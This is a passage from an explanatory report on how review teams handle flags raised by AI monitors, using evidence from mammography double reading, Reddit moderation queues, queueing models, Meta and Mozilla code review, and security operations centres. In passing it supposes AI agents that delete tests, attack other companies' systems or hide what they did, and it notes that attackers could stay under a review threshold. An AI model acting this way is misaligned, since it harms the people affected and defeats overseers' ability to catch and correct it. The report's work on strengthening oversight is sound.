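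About a third of the women had a second reader who could not see the first reader's decision. Among women attending their first screening, when the first reader recommended recall, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader did not recommend recall, the second did in 2.3% of cases, whether or not they could see the first decision. Second readers seem to have been swayed somewhat by a colleague's decision to recall, but not by a decision against it.

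This finding may not carry over to second reviews of dismissed flags, though it seems encouraging for them because the second reviewer might copy a wrong dismissal. Nearly all mammograms are normal, so hearing that a colleague found nothing hardly changes what a reader expects. A dismissal with a plausible written reason might be more persuasive.

At the English centres, slightly fewer women were recalled where the second reader was blind to the first reader's decision (3.96% against 4.16%), with no clear difference in cancers found. Some of this may come from differences between centres, because first readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blind, even though they made their decisions first.

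Cooper and colleagues also describe a Dutch study in which centres recalled a woman if either reader wanted to. Blind double reading caught 83% of cancers, compared with 76% for non-blind reading, but it also had a higher recall rate (3.3% rather than 2.9%). Blinding led to fewer false alarms when a third reader settled disagreements and fewer missed cancers when there was no third reader, so its benefit to a company may depend on how the company settles disagreements.

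Second readers defer to some first readers more than others. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) analysed 83,265 screenings in north-east Scotland, where second readers could not see the first opinion unless they chose to look. Second readers agreed more often with first readers who had more experience than they did. Pairs that agreed more did not find measurably more or fewer cancers, but there were only 11 readers, and results varied so much between pairs that the study could have missed a real effect. De Vries and colleagues suggest letting newly qualified readers see the first opinion to learn from it.

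### Sending the second reading where the risk is

A company can have some flags reviewed once and others twice. A large Swedish trial tested this approach in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women, randomly assigned to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every examination. In the other, an AI system gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images.

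The AI-supported group had a detection rate of 80.5%, compared with 73.8% for standard double reading, and both groups had the same rate of false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were slightly rarer with AI support, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, the limit its designers had set in advance. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, radiologists' reading work fell by 44%, which works out to about 1.1 readings per woman instead of the standard two.

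The trial changed two things at once, so it can't show whether most second readings were unnecessary. The AI-supported group had fewer second readings and also had AI marks on the images. The marks may have helped radiologists find enough extra cancers to make up for those a second reader would have caught. To measure the effect of having fewer readers, the researchers would have needed a third group in which the AI marked the images and two radiologists still read every one. Even with that group, the trial would not show that one reader is enough for every mammogram, because the AI chose which women got only one.

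The trial does show that a screening programme can direct its second readings by risk, as part of a larger package, without losing accuracy. A review queue could gain a lot from doing the same. If the company in the example spends its 200 spare reviews on dismissed flags picked at random, it can expect to catch about 0.36 of the day's two missed problems. If a risk score placed three-quarters of the missed problems among the 200 highest-ranked flags, the company could expect to catch 1.2 with the same number of reviews.

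It is uncertain whether a score could do this. A flag that one reviewer has wrongly dismissed probably looks harmless, and the scoring system may rate it as harmless too, especially if the score comes from the same monitor whose summary misled the reviewer.

### When a second check is worth its cost

Whether a dismissed flag deserves another look depends on how often a second look finds a real problem and how much harm finding it would prevent. In the example, a second reviewer who checks randomly chosen dismissals and catches 80% of the real problems needs about 560 reviews to find one. At two minutes each, those reviews take nearly 19 hours. They also produce about 56 false confirmations that somebody has to sort out. If the second reviewer becomes less careful and catches only 55% of the real problems, finding one takes 27 hours.

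Spending nineteen hours is hard to justify if the missed flag concerns a deleted test, but worthwhile if it concerns an agent attacking another company's systems. Second reviews are therefore most useful for flags that could involve serious harm and for kinds of flag that single reviewers often get wrong. They are less useful where reviewers already catch nearly everything, or where false confirmations do almost as much harm as misses.

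Blinding keeps the second reviewer from copying the first verdict or using it as a reason to read less, but it does not guarantee effort. The partners in the chemical-plant experiment could not see each other's findings, and they still checked less than people working alone. A company can also easily reveal the first verdict by accident. If it sends only dismissed flags for a second review, in a separate list, the second reviewers know what the first ones decided. Mixing the dismissed flags, unlabelled, with flags that nobody has read would avoid this.

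Individual feedback affects how hard reviewers try. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, expecting it was enough to restore the advantage of having two people. But feedback does not protect a reviewer from being swayed by a persuasive first verdict, and it can make matters worse if the company scores reviewers by how often they agree, since the easiest way to agree is to copy. Scores based on seeded cases avoid that problem because the right answer does not depend on a colleague's opinion. The two measures address different weaknesses, so it makes sense to use both, although none of these experiments tested them together.

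## How do some flags get reviewed twice while others get no review?

A company that plans its second reviews can assign them to the flags where they help most. Without a plan, a flag gets a second review only if two people happen to open it.

### Picking at random

Suppose that a list holds N flags, that reviewers pick from it at random, and that nothing on the list shows which flags someone has already opened. One pick has a 1/N chance of landing on any particular flag, so it misses that flag with probability 1 − 1/N. If the picks are independent, k of them all miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^k. The expected number of flags that at least one reviewer has opened is therefore:

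N × (1 − (1 − 1/N)^k)

In the example of 1,000 flags and 1,200 reviews a day, each flag has about a 30.1% chance of never being picked. The group opens about 699 flags, leaves 301 unread and uses the other 501 reviews on flags that someone has already read. On average, three of the day's ten real problems are among the unread flags.

Repeat reviews have some value, because a second reviewer may catch what the first one missed. If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated and one confirmation is enough, the group confirms about 6.2 of the ten real problems, compared with 8 if every flag got exactly one review. The repeats also raise the number of harmless flags wrongly confirmed from 99 to about 112.

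Hiring more people is an expensive remedy, because the more flags the group has read, the more likely the next pick is to be a repeat:

| Reviewers | Reviews a day | Flags opened | Flags never opened | Repeat reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,200 | 699 | 301 | 501 |
| 10 | 2,400 | 909 | 91 | 1,491 |
| 15 | 3,600 | 973 | 27 | 2,627 |
| 20 | 4,800 | 992 | 8 | 3,808 |

Twenty reviewers who pick at random still leave about eight flags unopened, while five who divide the list among themselves leave none.

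The formula describes a badly run queue, such as one where reviewers work from separate copies of a spreadsheet. A tool that removes each flag as soon as someone gives a verdict prevents most repeats, because two reviewers can then overlap only while both have the same flag open. If five reviewers start the morning with 1,000 flags and pick at random, they would overlap only about 20 times that day. The risk rises as the list gets shorter. If 20 unfinished flags remain and colleagues have four of them open, a reviewer picking at random has a one in five chance of choosing a flag that is already open.

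### Picking from the top of the list

Reviewers who start at the top of the same list choose the same flag far more often than reviewers who pick at random. For a list of N flags, let p₁ be the chance that a reviewer chooses the first flag, p₂ the chance of the second, and so on. If two reviewers with the same habits choose at the same moment, the chance that they choose the same flag is p₁² + p₂² + … + p_N². This sum is smallest when every flag is equally likely to be chosen, when it equals 1/N, or 0.1% for a list of 1,000. If both reviewers take the top flag 60% of the time and the next one 40% of the time, the sum is 0.36 + 0.16, or 52%.

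The difference in overlap between picking flags at random and picking from the top of the list grows with the number of reviewers. If five reviewers each pick at random from 1,000 flags, the chance that at least two pick the same one is about 1%. If all five choose between the top two flags, at least three must pick the same one.

How reviewers pick flags also affects which ones nobody reads. Random picking scatters the unread flags across the list, while picking from the top leaves them at the bottom. If the newest flags come first and reviewers can't keep up, the oldest flags stay unread, and each new arrival pushes them further down.

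### Collisions among Reddit moderators

Volunteer moderators on Reddit work from a shared queue of posts and comments that users or automated filters have reported. In 2025, Bajpai and Chandrasekharan surveyed 110 of them and found that 74.5% had experienced a collision, 13.6% had not, and the rest were unsure. Most of those who had experienced collisions called them rare or occasional. Many who had frequent collisions belonged to large teams in large communities. One moderator complained that collisions wasted time when the team nearly always had a backlog.

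The survey shows that collisions are a familiar problem, but it doesn't measure what share of reviews they waste. Moderators may also fail to notice them. One moderator usually discovered a collision only when trying to ban a user whom a colleague had already banned, or when two moderator comments appeared on the same post. If two moderators both read and approve a harmless post, they may see no sign of the collision.

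Some moderators had found ways to avoid reviewing the same items. They refreshed the queue more often, worked through it in reverse, or started from the middle. One had built a team spread across time zones. Working in a different order spreads reviews across the queue, much as random picking would, but only if moderators don't all choose the same order, such as starting from the bottom.

Reddit also introduced activity indicators, which show when other moderators are working in the queue. One moderator used them to decide when to stay out of the queue. Another found them too subtle and unreliable to be worth watching. The indicators also depend on the whole team using the newer version of the site, and 53 of the 110 respondents used the old version for at least some of their work. If an indicator covers only part of a team, a report that looks free may be open on a colleague's screen.

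A queue can also remove an item too early. Moderators complained that a report vanished from Reddit's queue after their first action on it, even when they still had to lock the discussion or ban the user. An AI flag could likewise disappear once a reviewer suspends the agent, leaving colleagues with no reminder to restore a test the agent deleted.

### A simulated queue

An earlier paper, *Modeling the Modqueue* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2024), uses a simulation to measure how much faster a team of moderators would be without collisions, which moderators cannot show in a survey. The simulation starts with 100 reports, each of which takes five time steps to review, and a team of two to ten moderators. Everyone sees the reports in the same order. A free moderator takes the first unfinished report with 60% probability and the second with 40% probability, even if a colleague is already reading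 it. When one moderator finishes a report, anyone else reading it stops and chooses again. Each run ends when no reports are left, and each experiment consists of 100 runs.

Without collisions, ten moderators would need 50 steps to do the 500 steps of work, but they took an average of 208.3. Each started about 60 reports and finished ten. Going from two moderators to ten should have cut the time by 80% but cut it by only 35%, because most of the added people were reading reports that a colleague already had open.

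Even 208 steps looks slightly too low. Under the rules as described, a team can have at most two different reports open at once, so 100 reports should take at least 250 steps. The lower figure probably comes from how the program counts the step in which a moderator switches reports.

Bajpai and Chandrasekharan then changed the order in which moderators saw the list. Showing it in reverse to half the team cut collisions by 50% and completion time by 36%, averaged over the team sizes. Giving each moderator a separate random order cut collisions by 61% and time by 54%, which brought the average to within 11% of the ideal. Random orders worked better because they give everyone a different starting point, while reversing the list only splits the team into two groups whose members still collide with one another.

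In another set of runs, moderators kept the same order but could notice that a colleague had a report open. A setting between 0 and 1 determined how often they noticed and chose something else. Each increase of 0.2 shortened the work by about 11% on average. At a setting of 1, collisions disappeared and the team reached the ideal time. This supports having reviewers claim flags. If every reviewer can see what colleagues have claimed and skips it, they can all work from the top of one list without overlapping.

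Bajpai and Chandrasekharan warn that their baseline is artificial and that real moderators may waste much less time. In the simulation, nobody takes a break, no new reports arrive, and every report takes equally long. Under the 60/40 rule, which comes from research on how people look at search results, moderators never look past the second report. The improvements are measured against this crowded baseline, so a company should not expect to halve its review time by shuffling its list. In the survey, moderators described working in different orders and at different hours, which would already prevent many of the simulated collisions.

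Shuffling ignores urgency, which these completion times don't reflect. A trivial flag is as likely to come first as one about an agent that is attacking another company's systems. A company could reduce this problem by sorting flags into levels of urgency and shuffling only within each level, but the most urgent level may contain so few flags that reviewers still pick the same ones. Claiming flags lets reviewers take the most urgent first without duplicating each other's work.

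Avoiding collisions can also affect what each reviewer reads. In some runs, Bajpai and Chandrasekharan labelled about half the reports as toxic and alternated them with harmless ones to give moderators regular breaks. When moderators also avoided every report that a colleague had open, their longest streak of toxic reports increased, because they sometimes skipped the harmless report that would have interrupted it.

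### Leaving the hard ones

Reviewers can also see part of a flag's contents before they decide whether to take it. Some of the Reddit moderators admitted skipping reports they were unsure about so that someone more experienced could decide. One thought it was better to wait than to act too fast and regret it. Some left a note or messaged a colleague when they skipped a report, while others mentioned no further step. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan could not ask the others whether they had taken one, so the survey does not show how often moderators skip a report without telling anyone.

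When reviewers skip hard flags more often than easy ones, the flags left in the queue soon become mostly hard. Suppose that 900 of the day's 1,000 flags are easy and 100 are hard, and that each reviewer independently skips 20% of the easy flags and 80% of the hard ones. After five reviewers have gone through the list, almost no easy flags remain, but about 33 hard ones do. All five reviewers have looked at each of those 33 flags, but a log that records only verdicts would have no entries for them.

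Field studies in medicine suggest that people choose easier work from a shared list, especially under pressure. KC, Staats and colleagues (2017), in *Task Selection and Workload*, studied more than 90,000 patient visits over two years in a hospital emergency department where doctors chose patients from a common queue. As the workload rose, doctors became more likely to choose easier patients. This helped them treat more patients in the short term, but the doctors who did it more often were less productive in the long run.

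The paper also includes a laboratory experiment, which is best set aside. Many Co-Authors, a website that records where the data in Francesca Gino's joint papers came from, lists her as involved in collecting the experiment's data. Her three co-authors said they had never had the raw data. They also said she had no part in collecting the hospital data.

Pay can make people even more selective. West Virginia University's *As patients wait for imaging results, WVU research links delays* (2023) describes a study of 115 remote radiologists who chose scans from a shared pool, often for a fixed fee per scan. The data covered more than 2.1 million scans from 62 hospitals. The radiologists often took low-priority scans that paid well for the effort while higher-priority scans that paid less well were waiting. Radiology Business' *Remote radiologists prioritize financial gain when choosing reads*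 quotes the researchers' explanation that reading takes little of the total time, so the attractive scans were finished sooner because radiologists picked them up sooner.

Bernardo Quiroga, one of the researchers, said the data did not suggest that radiologists were putting off medically urgent scans. The highest share of late scans was in a category with low medical urgency but some practical urgency, such as scans that patients needed before going home. Professional norms and clear labels may have kept urgent scans from being delayed. Flags may lack that protection, because a reviewer often can't tell how serious a flag is until she has read it. If her company counts completed reviews, she also has much the same incentive as the radiologists to put off long reviews.

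Even people with their own list put the quick jobs first. Ibanez and colleagues (2018), in *Discretionary Task Ordering*, analysed 2.4 million diagnoses by radiologists whose cases had been randomly assigned to individual queues. The doctors tended to bring forward cases they expected to finish quickly and to group similar cases together. Reordering made them slower overall, although the slowdown shrank with experience. Kagan (2026), in *What's in a Queue?*, attributes the slowdown to the time doctors spent looking through the queue for the next case.

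Kagan's experiments suggest that starting with the easy flags can help reviewers. Online workers filled simulated grocery orders of different sizes, each from a separate queue. Those who chose to do the small orders first made more mistakes, but the sequence did not seem to be the cause, because the link disappeared when Kagan compared each worker's results only with that same worker's other results. When the software made people start with the small orders, error rates were about 30% lower than when they chose freely or worked in order of arrival. Weaker workers gained the most, apparently because the difficulty increased gradually.

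Starting with short jobs also reduces the average wait. If a reviewer has two flags that take two minutes each and one that takes 20, and does the short ones first, the waits are 2, 4 and 24 minutes, an average of 10. Doing the long one first raises the average to 22.

However, Kagan's workers had to complete every order, so they could postpone a large one but not leave it for someone else. In a shared queue, a hard flag that one reviewer avoids can stay until another reviewer takes it, while new easy flags keep arriving.

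A small change to the running example shows how this can leave hard flags waiting. Suppose 980 of the 1,000 daily flags take two minutes each and the other 20 take 20 minutes each. The work takes 2,360 minutes, and five reviewers have 2,400 between them, so they can finish everything. One day a reviewer is ill, which leaves 1,920 minutes. If the other four work in order of arrival, they review about 81% of the flags, including 16 of the 20 long ones. If they do the short flags first, they review 96% of the flags but none of the long ones.

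A manager who counted only completed reviews would prefer the second result, but the long flags may include the most serious cases, such as an agent that worked for hours and hid what it did. When the fifth reviewer returns, the team has 40 spare minutes a day. If the reviewers still do the short flags first, they spend the first day's spare time on the 20 short ones left over. They can then clear two extra long flags a day, so the backlog takes 11 working days to clear.

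The average waiting time would hardly reveal the problem either, because it affects so few flags. Health Imaging's *How one radiology department leveraged a semi-automated workflow* describes a Texas hospital where plain X-rays piled up despite rules and incentives to get radiologists to read them. After software began adding some of them to the radiologists' worklists, the average turnaround fell only from 43 minutes to 41, but complaints about unread X-rays stopped. The complaints may have come from a few long waits that barely affected the average. A company could look for the same pattern by tracking its oldest unread flags and how many people have opened each one without giving a verdict.

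Sorting the list by age would return neglected flags to the top, and some Reddit moderators already start with the oldest report because it seems fairer. But if every reviewer does this, they will all choose the same flag. Having reviewers claim flags would prevent this, provided that a claim expires when the reviewer abandons the flag. Reviewers could still skip a hard flag by leaving it unclaimed and taking the next one.

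## Should a flag go to a team or to a named person?

When each flag is assigned to a named person, a reviewer cannot leave a hard one for a colleague, because nobody else will take it. Assignment also keeps two reviewers from working on the same flag. But a flag can then wait for a busy reviewer while a colleague has nothing to do.

### How much waiting a shared queue saves

Suppose that two reviewers each handle 10 flags an hour, so that a review takes six minutes on average, and that 16 flags arrive every hour. If software sends each flag at random to one of two separate lists, each reviewer receives eight an hour. With λ for the flags that reach one list in an hour and μ for the number its reviewer can handle, the standard formula for the average time from arrival to decision is:

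W = 1/(μ − λ)

This gives 1/(10 − 8), or half an hour. The flag spends 24 of those 30 minutes waiting and six being read.

Now suppose that both reviewers take the oldest flag from one shared queue whenever they are free. They are busy for a share ρ of their time, here 16/20, or 0.8. The formula for two reviewers is:

W = 1/(μ × (1 − ρ²))

The average flag gets its decision in 1/(10 × 0.36) hours, or 16.7 minutes. That is 13 minutes sooner, with the same two people doing the same work.

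A shared queue saves time because it prevents one reviewer from sitting idle while a flag waits for the other. With separate lists, that happens for about a quarter of the day, since each reviewer is idle 20% of the time and has at least one flag waiting behind the one she is reading 64% of the time. Larger teams gain more. If the 1,000 daily flags in the running example arrive at random over eight hours, five reviewers with separate lists finish a flag an average of 12 minutes after it arrives, compared with 3.5 minutes if they share a queue.

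Sunar, Tu and Ziya (2021) call this advantage well established for identical servers and identical jobs, provided that the jobs make no decisions of their own, as customers do when they leave a long line. Flags meet that last condition, but flags and reviewers are far from identical. A specialist may settle in two minutes a flag that takes a colleague twenty.

The formulas also assume that flags arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones. For a single reviewer, Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, give the standard formula for the average wait before a review begins:

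wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average review time

Here c² measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average). The example has c² = 1, so the wait is 4 × 1 × 6 = 24 minutes, as above. If every review took exactly six minutes, c² would be zero and the wait would halve to 12 minutes. If a few very long transcripts raised c² to 3, the wait would double to 48 minutes.

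Separate lists look worse than they need to when flags are assigned at random. A company would get much of the benefit of a shared list by sending each new flag to the shorter list.

The most doubtful assumption is that people work equally fast under both arrangements. If sharing slows each reviewer from 10 flags an hour to about 9.06, the shared queue also takes 30 minutes and its advantage is gone. The table gives this break-even speed for other workloads:

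| Flags arriving per hour | Separate lists | Shared queue | Break-even speed in the shared queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 minutes | 8 minutes | 8.1 flags an hour |
| 16 | 30 minutes | 16.7 minutes | 9.06 flags an hour |
| 18 | 60 minutes | 31.6 minutes | 9.5 flags an hour |

Busy teams save the most time by sharing flags, but a slowdown also hurts them most, because a small loss of speed adds a lot of waiting when a team is near full capacity. At 18 flags an hour, a 5% slowdown is enough to cancel the benefit.

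### Do people slow down when they share?

In *Impact of Queue Configuration on Service Time*, Wang and Zhou (2018) used checkout records and video from a supermarket where some cashiers shared a line and others had their own. At equal queue lengths, cashiers with their own line were about 10.7% faster than those who shared one, mainly because of social loafing. The effect of sharing on queue length offset part of this, so service in shared lines took 6.86% longer overall. In the two-reviewer example, reviews that took 6.86% longer would raise the shared queue's average from 16.7 minutes to about 24, which is still better than the 30 minutes for separate queues. A slowdown of the full 10.7% would cancel the benefit.

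*Humans Are Not Machines* (Shunko, Niederhoff and Rosokha, 2018) also found in behavioural experiments that a single shared queue slowed workers down. Workers also slowed down when they could not easily see how many customers were waiting, although pay that rewarded speed could offset or even reverse the effect of poor visibility.

In August 2008, the emergency department of a northern California hospital replaced its shared queue with a separate queue for each doctor. Song, Tucker and Murrell (2013), in *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling*, analysed about 231,000 visits from before and after the switch. Before it, patients waited in a common pool, and a nurse assigned a doctor only when a bed became free. Afterwards, the nurse assigned a doctor soon after the patient arrived. The nurse followed a fixed rotation under both systems, so doctors couldn't pick easy patients.

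Waits became shorter after the change, although queueing theory predicts longer ones. The published version of *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* links the switch to a 17% shorter stay and a 9% shorter wait, compared with an area for minor cases that kept its old system. For a typical patient, that meant 39 fewer minutes in the department, including four fewer in the waiting room. Doctors did not seem to save time by doing less for patients. Song and colleagues found no significant change in X-ray orders or hospital admissions, and deaths in the department did not rise.

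Part of the gain may have come from how doctors worked near the end of a shift. They stopped receiving patients two hours before going home, and under the old system a doctor who slowed down before that cut-off could leave people in the waiting room for the next shift. After the switch, those people were already assigned to a doctor, and doctors discharged patients faster, particularly in the two hours before the cut-off.

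Along with ownership, however, the switch gave each doctor a set of beds and two nurses, which made it easier to keep patients moving. A reviewer reading a two-minute conversation also has no equivalent of the test result a doctor can chase to shorten a stay. The hospital's experience is more relevant to long investigations, where a reviewer has to ask an engineer for records and wait for the reply.

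*Queue Configurations and Operational Performance* (Song, Armony and Roels, 2024) reports two online experiments in which people with their own queues worked faster without losing quality, partly because they were less likely to underestimate their workload. Feeling responsible for the cases still waiting slowed them down, apparently by distracting them from the case in hand. This suggests that ownership itself may not be what speeds people up, and that a company might gain some speed just by showing reviewers the size of their fair share of a shared queue.

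Assigning work can also slow it down. Chan (2016), in *Teamwork and Moral Hazard*, studied another emergency department, where doctors worked in pairs. In one arrangement, a nurse assigned each patient to one of the two doctors. In the other, the doctors divided the patients between themselves, and they worked 11% to 15% faster, according to Chan's 2014 draft. When the nurse assigned patients, doctors who expected many more arrivals kept their current patients longer, because a doctor who looked busy was less likely to get the next one. This did not work when the doctors divided the patients themselves, because a colleague in the same room could see how busy the doctor really was.

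Chan's result is compatible with the Californian one because the Californian nurse followed a rotation that ignored how busy each doctor looked. If a review team instead sends each flag to the reviewer with the shortest list, reviewers can avoid new work by leaving old flags open.

### Naming one reviewer at Meta

At Meta, engineers can ask a particular person or a whole team to review a code change. The company suspected that team requests were slow because every member expected someone else to respond. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that tested this by randomly dividing 12,500 engineers into two equal groups. For one group, team requests worked as before. For the other, software added a named reviewer to each team request, chosen at random from the three people a recommendation system ranked highest.

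Naming someone cut the time in review by 11.6%. This includes waiting and reviewing, but not the time authors spent reworking their code. Reviewers did not seem to rush, since the time they spent looking at each change did not differ significantly. Rigby and colleagues also found no significant slowdown in changes that already had a named reviewer, despite one engineer's worry that the named reviewers would neglect their other reviews.

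The authors who got the new system were chosen at random, so this is the strongest evidence here that naming a person speeds up a review. It doesn't show exactly why, because the named reviewers had a new responsibility but were also likely to know the code or its author, and presumably got a personal notification.

Rigby and colleagues also did not measure how many defects reviewers caught. Viewing time is a weak substitute, as the circuit-board experiment showed. The team stayed on every request, so another member could still do the review. Their experiment therefore shows the effect of adding a named person to a team, but not how a named person would do without the team.

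### Group requests at Mozilla

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also lets developers send code changes to a group or an individual for review. *Group versus Individual Review Requests* (Kucera, Feitosa and colleagues, 2026) examined 66,318 changes. About a third began with a request to a group alone, and 63% began with a request to individuals alone. The study measured review quality by whether the change later caused a regression, meaning it broke a feature that used to work.

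Kucera and colleagues adjusted for factors such as the size of the change and the author's experience, and found that the odds of a regression were 0.70 times as high with a group request as with an individual one. If a change had a 25% chance of causing a regression after an individual request, its chance would be about 19% after a group request. Reviewers also accepted group requests about three and a half hours sooner, but the type of request accounted for only 0.04% of the variation in speed that the statistical model explained. The researchers call the difference in speed negligible.

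Group requests did not attract more reviewers. Changes sent to a group and changes sent to a named person both got an average of 1.16 completed reviews. Kucera and colleagues also looked at the length of the discussion, the author's experience, whether the author was on Mozilla's staff, and the automatic rules that generate some of the requests. None of these explained the difference. They suggest that people who choose a change themselves may be better suited to review it than people the author picks, but they didn't test this. Differences between Mozilla's teams are another possible explanation.

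Letting doctors choose their own patients was a problem in the emergency department where they picked easier ones as the workload rose. Letting reviewers choose could still improve code review if they pick changes they understand. Kucera and colleagues left out unfinished and abandoned changes, so their sample might miss the ones nobody chose. However, they report no correlation between the type of request and whether a change was finished.

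The Meta and Mozilla results can both be right. Meta's random assignment should have made the two groups of changes similar, so the new system explains the faster reviews. At Mozilla, authors and automatic rules decided where each request went. If authors tend to send their riskiest changes to an expert by name, those changes may cause more regressions even when the expert reviews them well. A statistical adjustment can correct for this only to the extent that the data capture how risky each change was.

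It is also possible that both effects are real, with a named person starting sooner and a volunteer from the group knowing the code better. Meta did not count regressions, so its experiment does not contradict the Mozilla finding on quality. The Mozilla study measured the time from request to acceptance, which includes the author's rework, so a shorter wait for the reviewer would be harder to detect. The comparisons also differ, because Meta added a person to a team while most Mozilla authors chose one or the other.

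### Why a long queue gets less careful reviews

A long queue can also change how carefully people review. Bartolucci and Vivo use a mathematical model to show that reviewers may check fewer AI outputs when they are busy, even if they are neither lazy nor tired. In the model, a reviewer glances at an output and estimates the probability π that it contains an error. An error that gets through causes a loss K. Checking reduces the remaining risk at a rate κ, but each unit of checking time carries a penalty θ because it delays everything else in the queue.

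The first moments of checking are worth κ × K × π per unit of time. If that is less than θ, the reviewer does better to skip the output. She therefore checks only outputs whose estimated risk is above this threshold:

π* = θ/(κK)

As the queue becomes more congested, θ and the threshold both rise. Bartolucci and Vivo give an example in which κ and K are both 2. When most outputs look moderately risky, θ settles at 0.426, and the reviewer checks anything with an estimated risk above 10.6%. They then make risky outputs more common without changing how many outputs arrive. Checking now takes more of the reviewer's time, so the queue grows, θ rises to 1.316 and the threshold rises to 32.9%. The reviewer no longer checks an output with a 25% risk of error, which is above the old threshold but below the new one.

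Outputs above the threshold also get less attention. The reviewer stops checking once the remaining risk has fallen to the threshold, because further checking would not be worth the effort. An output that starts with a 50% risk therefore has a 10.6% risk after review in the first case and a 32.9% risk in the second.

This is theory without field data, and it concerns checking AI drafts rather than flags. For a flag, the equivalent of skipping would be dismissing it after a quick glance. The formula suggests making sure reviewers know when a flag could involve serious harm, because a loss ten times as large lowers the threshold to a tenth if θ stays the same. Bartolucci and Vivo also warn that people who learn where the threshold lies could keep their attacks just below it, and they propose making some checks random.

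The model treats the whole team as a single reviewer, so it cannot directly compare shared and separate queues. But if long queues do make reviewers less careful, separate queues make the quality of a review depend on whose queue the flag joins. A reviewer with 40 flags waiting might glance at a session and dismiss it, when an idle colleague would have read it to the end.

### Combining a team with a named owner

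A shared queue suits short flags that any reviewer can judge, especially when they arrive in bursts and the team has little time to spare. It also lets the first free reviewer start on an urgent flag. A named person is more useful when a flag takes hours, depends on answers from other people or needs someone to confirm later that a deleted test has been restored. Naming someone also helps with flags that reviewers tend to avoid. But if each of the five reviewers owns 200 of the day's 1,000 flags and one is ill, her flags, which contain two real problems on average, wait until she returns or somebody reassigns them.

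A company can get most of both advantages by keeping the shared pool and naming one owner for each flag. Any free reviewer may review the flag, but the owner must make sure somebody does. This also removes the uncertainty behind the volunteer's dilemma. Meta's system works much like this, and after the experiment the company extended it to all changes assigned only to a team.

The company then has to decide how to choose the owner. Meta tried ranking less busy reviewers higher in the suggestions shown to authors. Authors often passed over the top suggestion when that person was a poor fit, and reviews got no faster. A rotation is simpler and gives nobody a reason to look busy. *Dedicated Vertical Physician Pilot in a Rotational Patient Assignment Emergency Department* (Hodgson, Monas and colleagues, 2026) describes one at the Mayo Clinic's emergency department in Arizona. A computer assigns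 each arriving patient to a doctor, and it stops assigning patients to that doctor two hours before the shift ends or after 17 patients, whichever comes first. A similar limit would keep one reviewer from owning more flags than she can follow up.

A rotation can become unfair if someone removes the easy cases. On five Mondays, the clinic took one doctor out of the rotation to see mostly patients with less serious problems. Hodgson and colleagues saw no consistent change in how long patients stayed, though they had only eight days of data, including the comparison days. Only one of the 29 responses from the other doctors was in favour of continuing, and many of their comments were complaints about losing the simpler patients. If an AI system clears the easy flags first, human owners will likewise get a harder mix, and a limit based on the old mix will be too high.

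It may also matter when the company names the owner. At Mozilla, changes that began with both a group and an individual request caused regressions about as often as changes with individual requests alone, although only 4% of changes began with both. If group requests work better because reviewers choose what they understand, naming someone at the start may lose that benefit. A company could instead make whoever claims a flag its owner, and name someone only if the flag is still unclaimed after, say, an hour. None of these studies tested this approach. It would delay the flags that reviewers most want to avoid by an hour, so flags that look urgent should have an owner from the start.

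## How do alerts get lost in security operations centres?

Naming an owner is harder when a flag has to pass through several teams. Computer security staff face this problem daily, because an alert about a possible attack may change hands several times before it reaches someone who can act on it. Most of these alerts, like most AI flags, turn out to be harmless.

### From a detection tool to a decision

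A security operations centre is a group that watches an organization's computers and networks for attacks. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) describes how a typical centre divides the work. Software collects alerts from many detection tools, and first-line analysts check them as they arrive. They escalate cases beyond their skill or remit to second-tier analysts, who work out which machines the attack has reached and may block the activity or deactivate an account. Large organizations may add specialists who search for hidden intruders or test the defences. Some centres have no tiers, and each analyst can handle a case alone.

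Cases also pass between shifts. *Ask Me Anything* (2017), a paper about a chat assistant for security staff, describes a working day in which an analyst starts with a briefing on open alerts and who is handling each investigation. At the end of the shift, the analysts report what they resolved and what is still open.

An alert can lose its owner at any of these points. First-line analysts typically have little or no authority to stop an attack, so they pass serious cases up to a specialist. The first analyst may then consider the case finished before the specialist has opened it, which leaves nobody responsible for it in the meantime unless a rule assigns it to one of them.

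The gap can be wider when an organization pays an outside company to watch its network. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed a lead analyst at one such company who could notify customers of an attack but had no authority to shut down their communications. A manager at another outsourced centre told Kokulu and colleagues that messages got lost because a client's IT staff and security staff were different people.

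A second tier also works differently from the second reader of a mammogram, because a specialist sees only the alerts that the first-line analyst escalates. If each recognizes 80% of the real attacks they see, the centre confirms only 64%, whereas two independent reviewers who both see every alert would catch 96%. The second tier does reduce false alarms. If specialists with the same error rates review the 107 confirmed flags in the running example, the number of harmless ones falls from 99 to about 10, and the number of real problems from 8 to about 6.

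Handovers can lose more alerts. If alerts go through four handovers and each one passes on 95% of the alerts it receives, only about 81% reach the end, however good the analysts are.

### The Target breach of 2013

In late 2013, attackers stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the American retailer Target, along with personal details of up to 70 million customers. They reportedly got in with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They installed malware on checkout terminals to copy card data and on an internal server to send it out.

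The Senate Commerce Committee staff report *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the attack from press reports, testimony and security companies' analyses, because Target had not finished its own investigation. Its account of the alerts relies heavily on a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation. The magazine's reporters spoke to more than ten former Target employees and eight people with specific knowledge of the hack, according to MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014).

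| Date in 2013 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 November | Attackers enter Target's network |
| About 28 November | Antivirus software detects malicious behaviour on a server |
| 30 November | Attackers install malware for sending data out, and a detection tool made by FireEye raises urgent alerts |
| 2–3 December | Attackers update the malware twice, FireEye's tool raises more alerts, and stolen data starts to leave |
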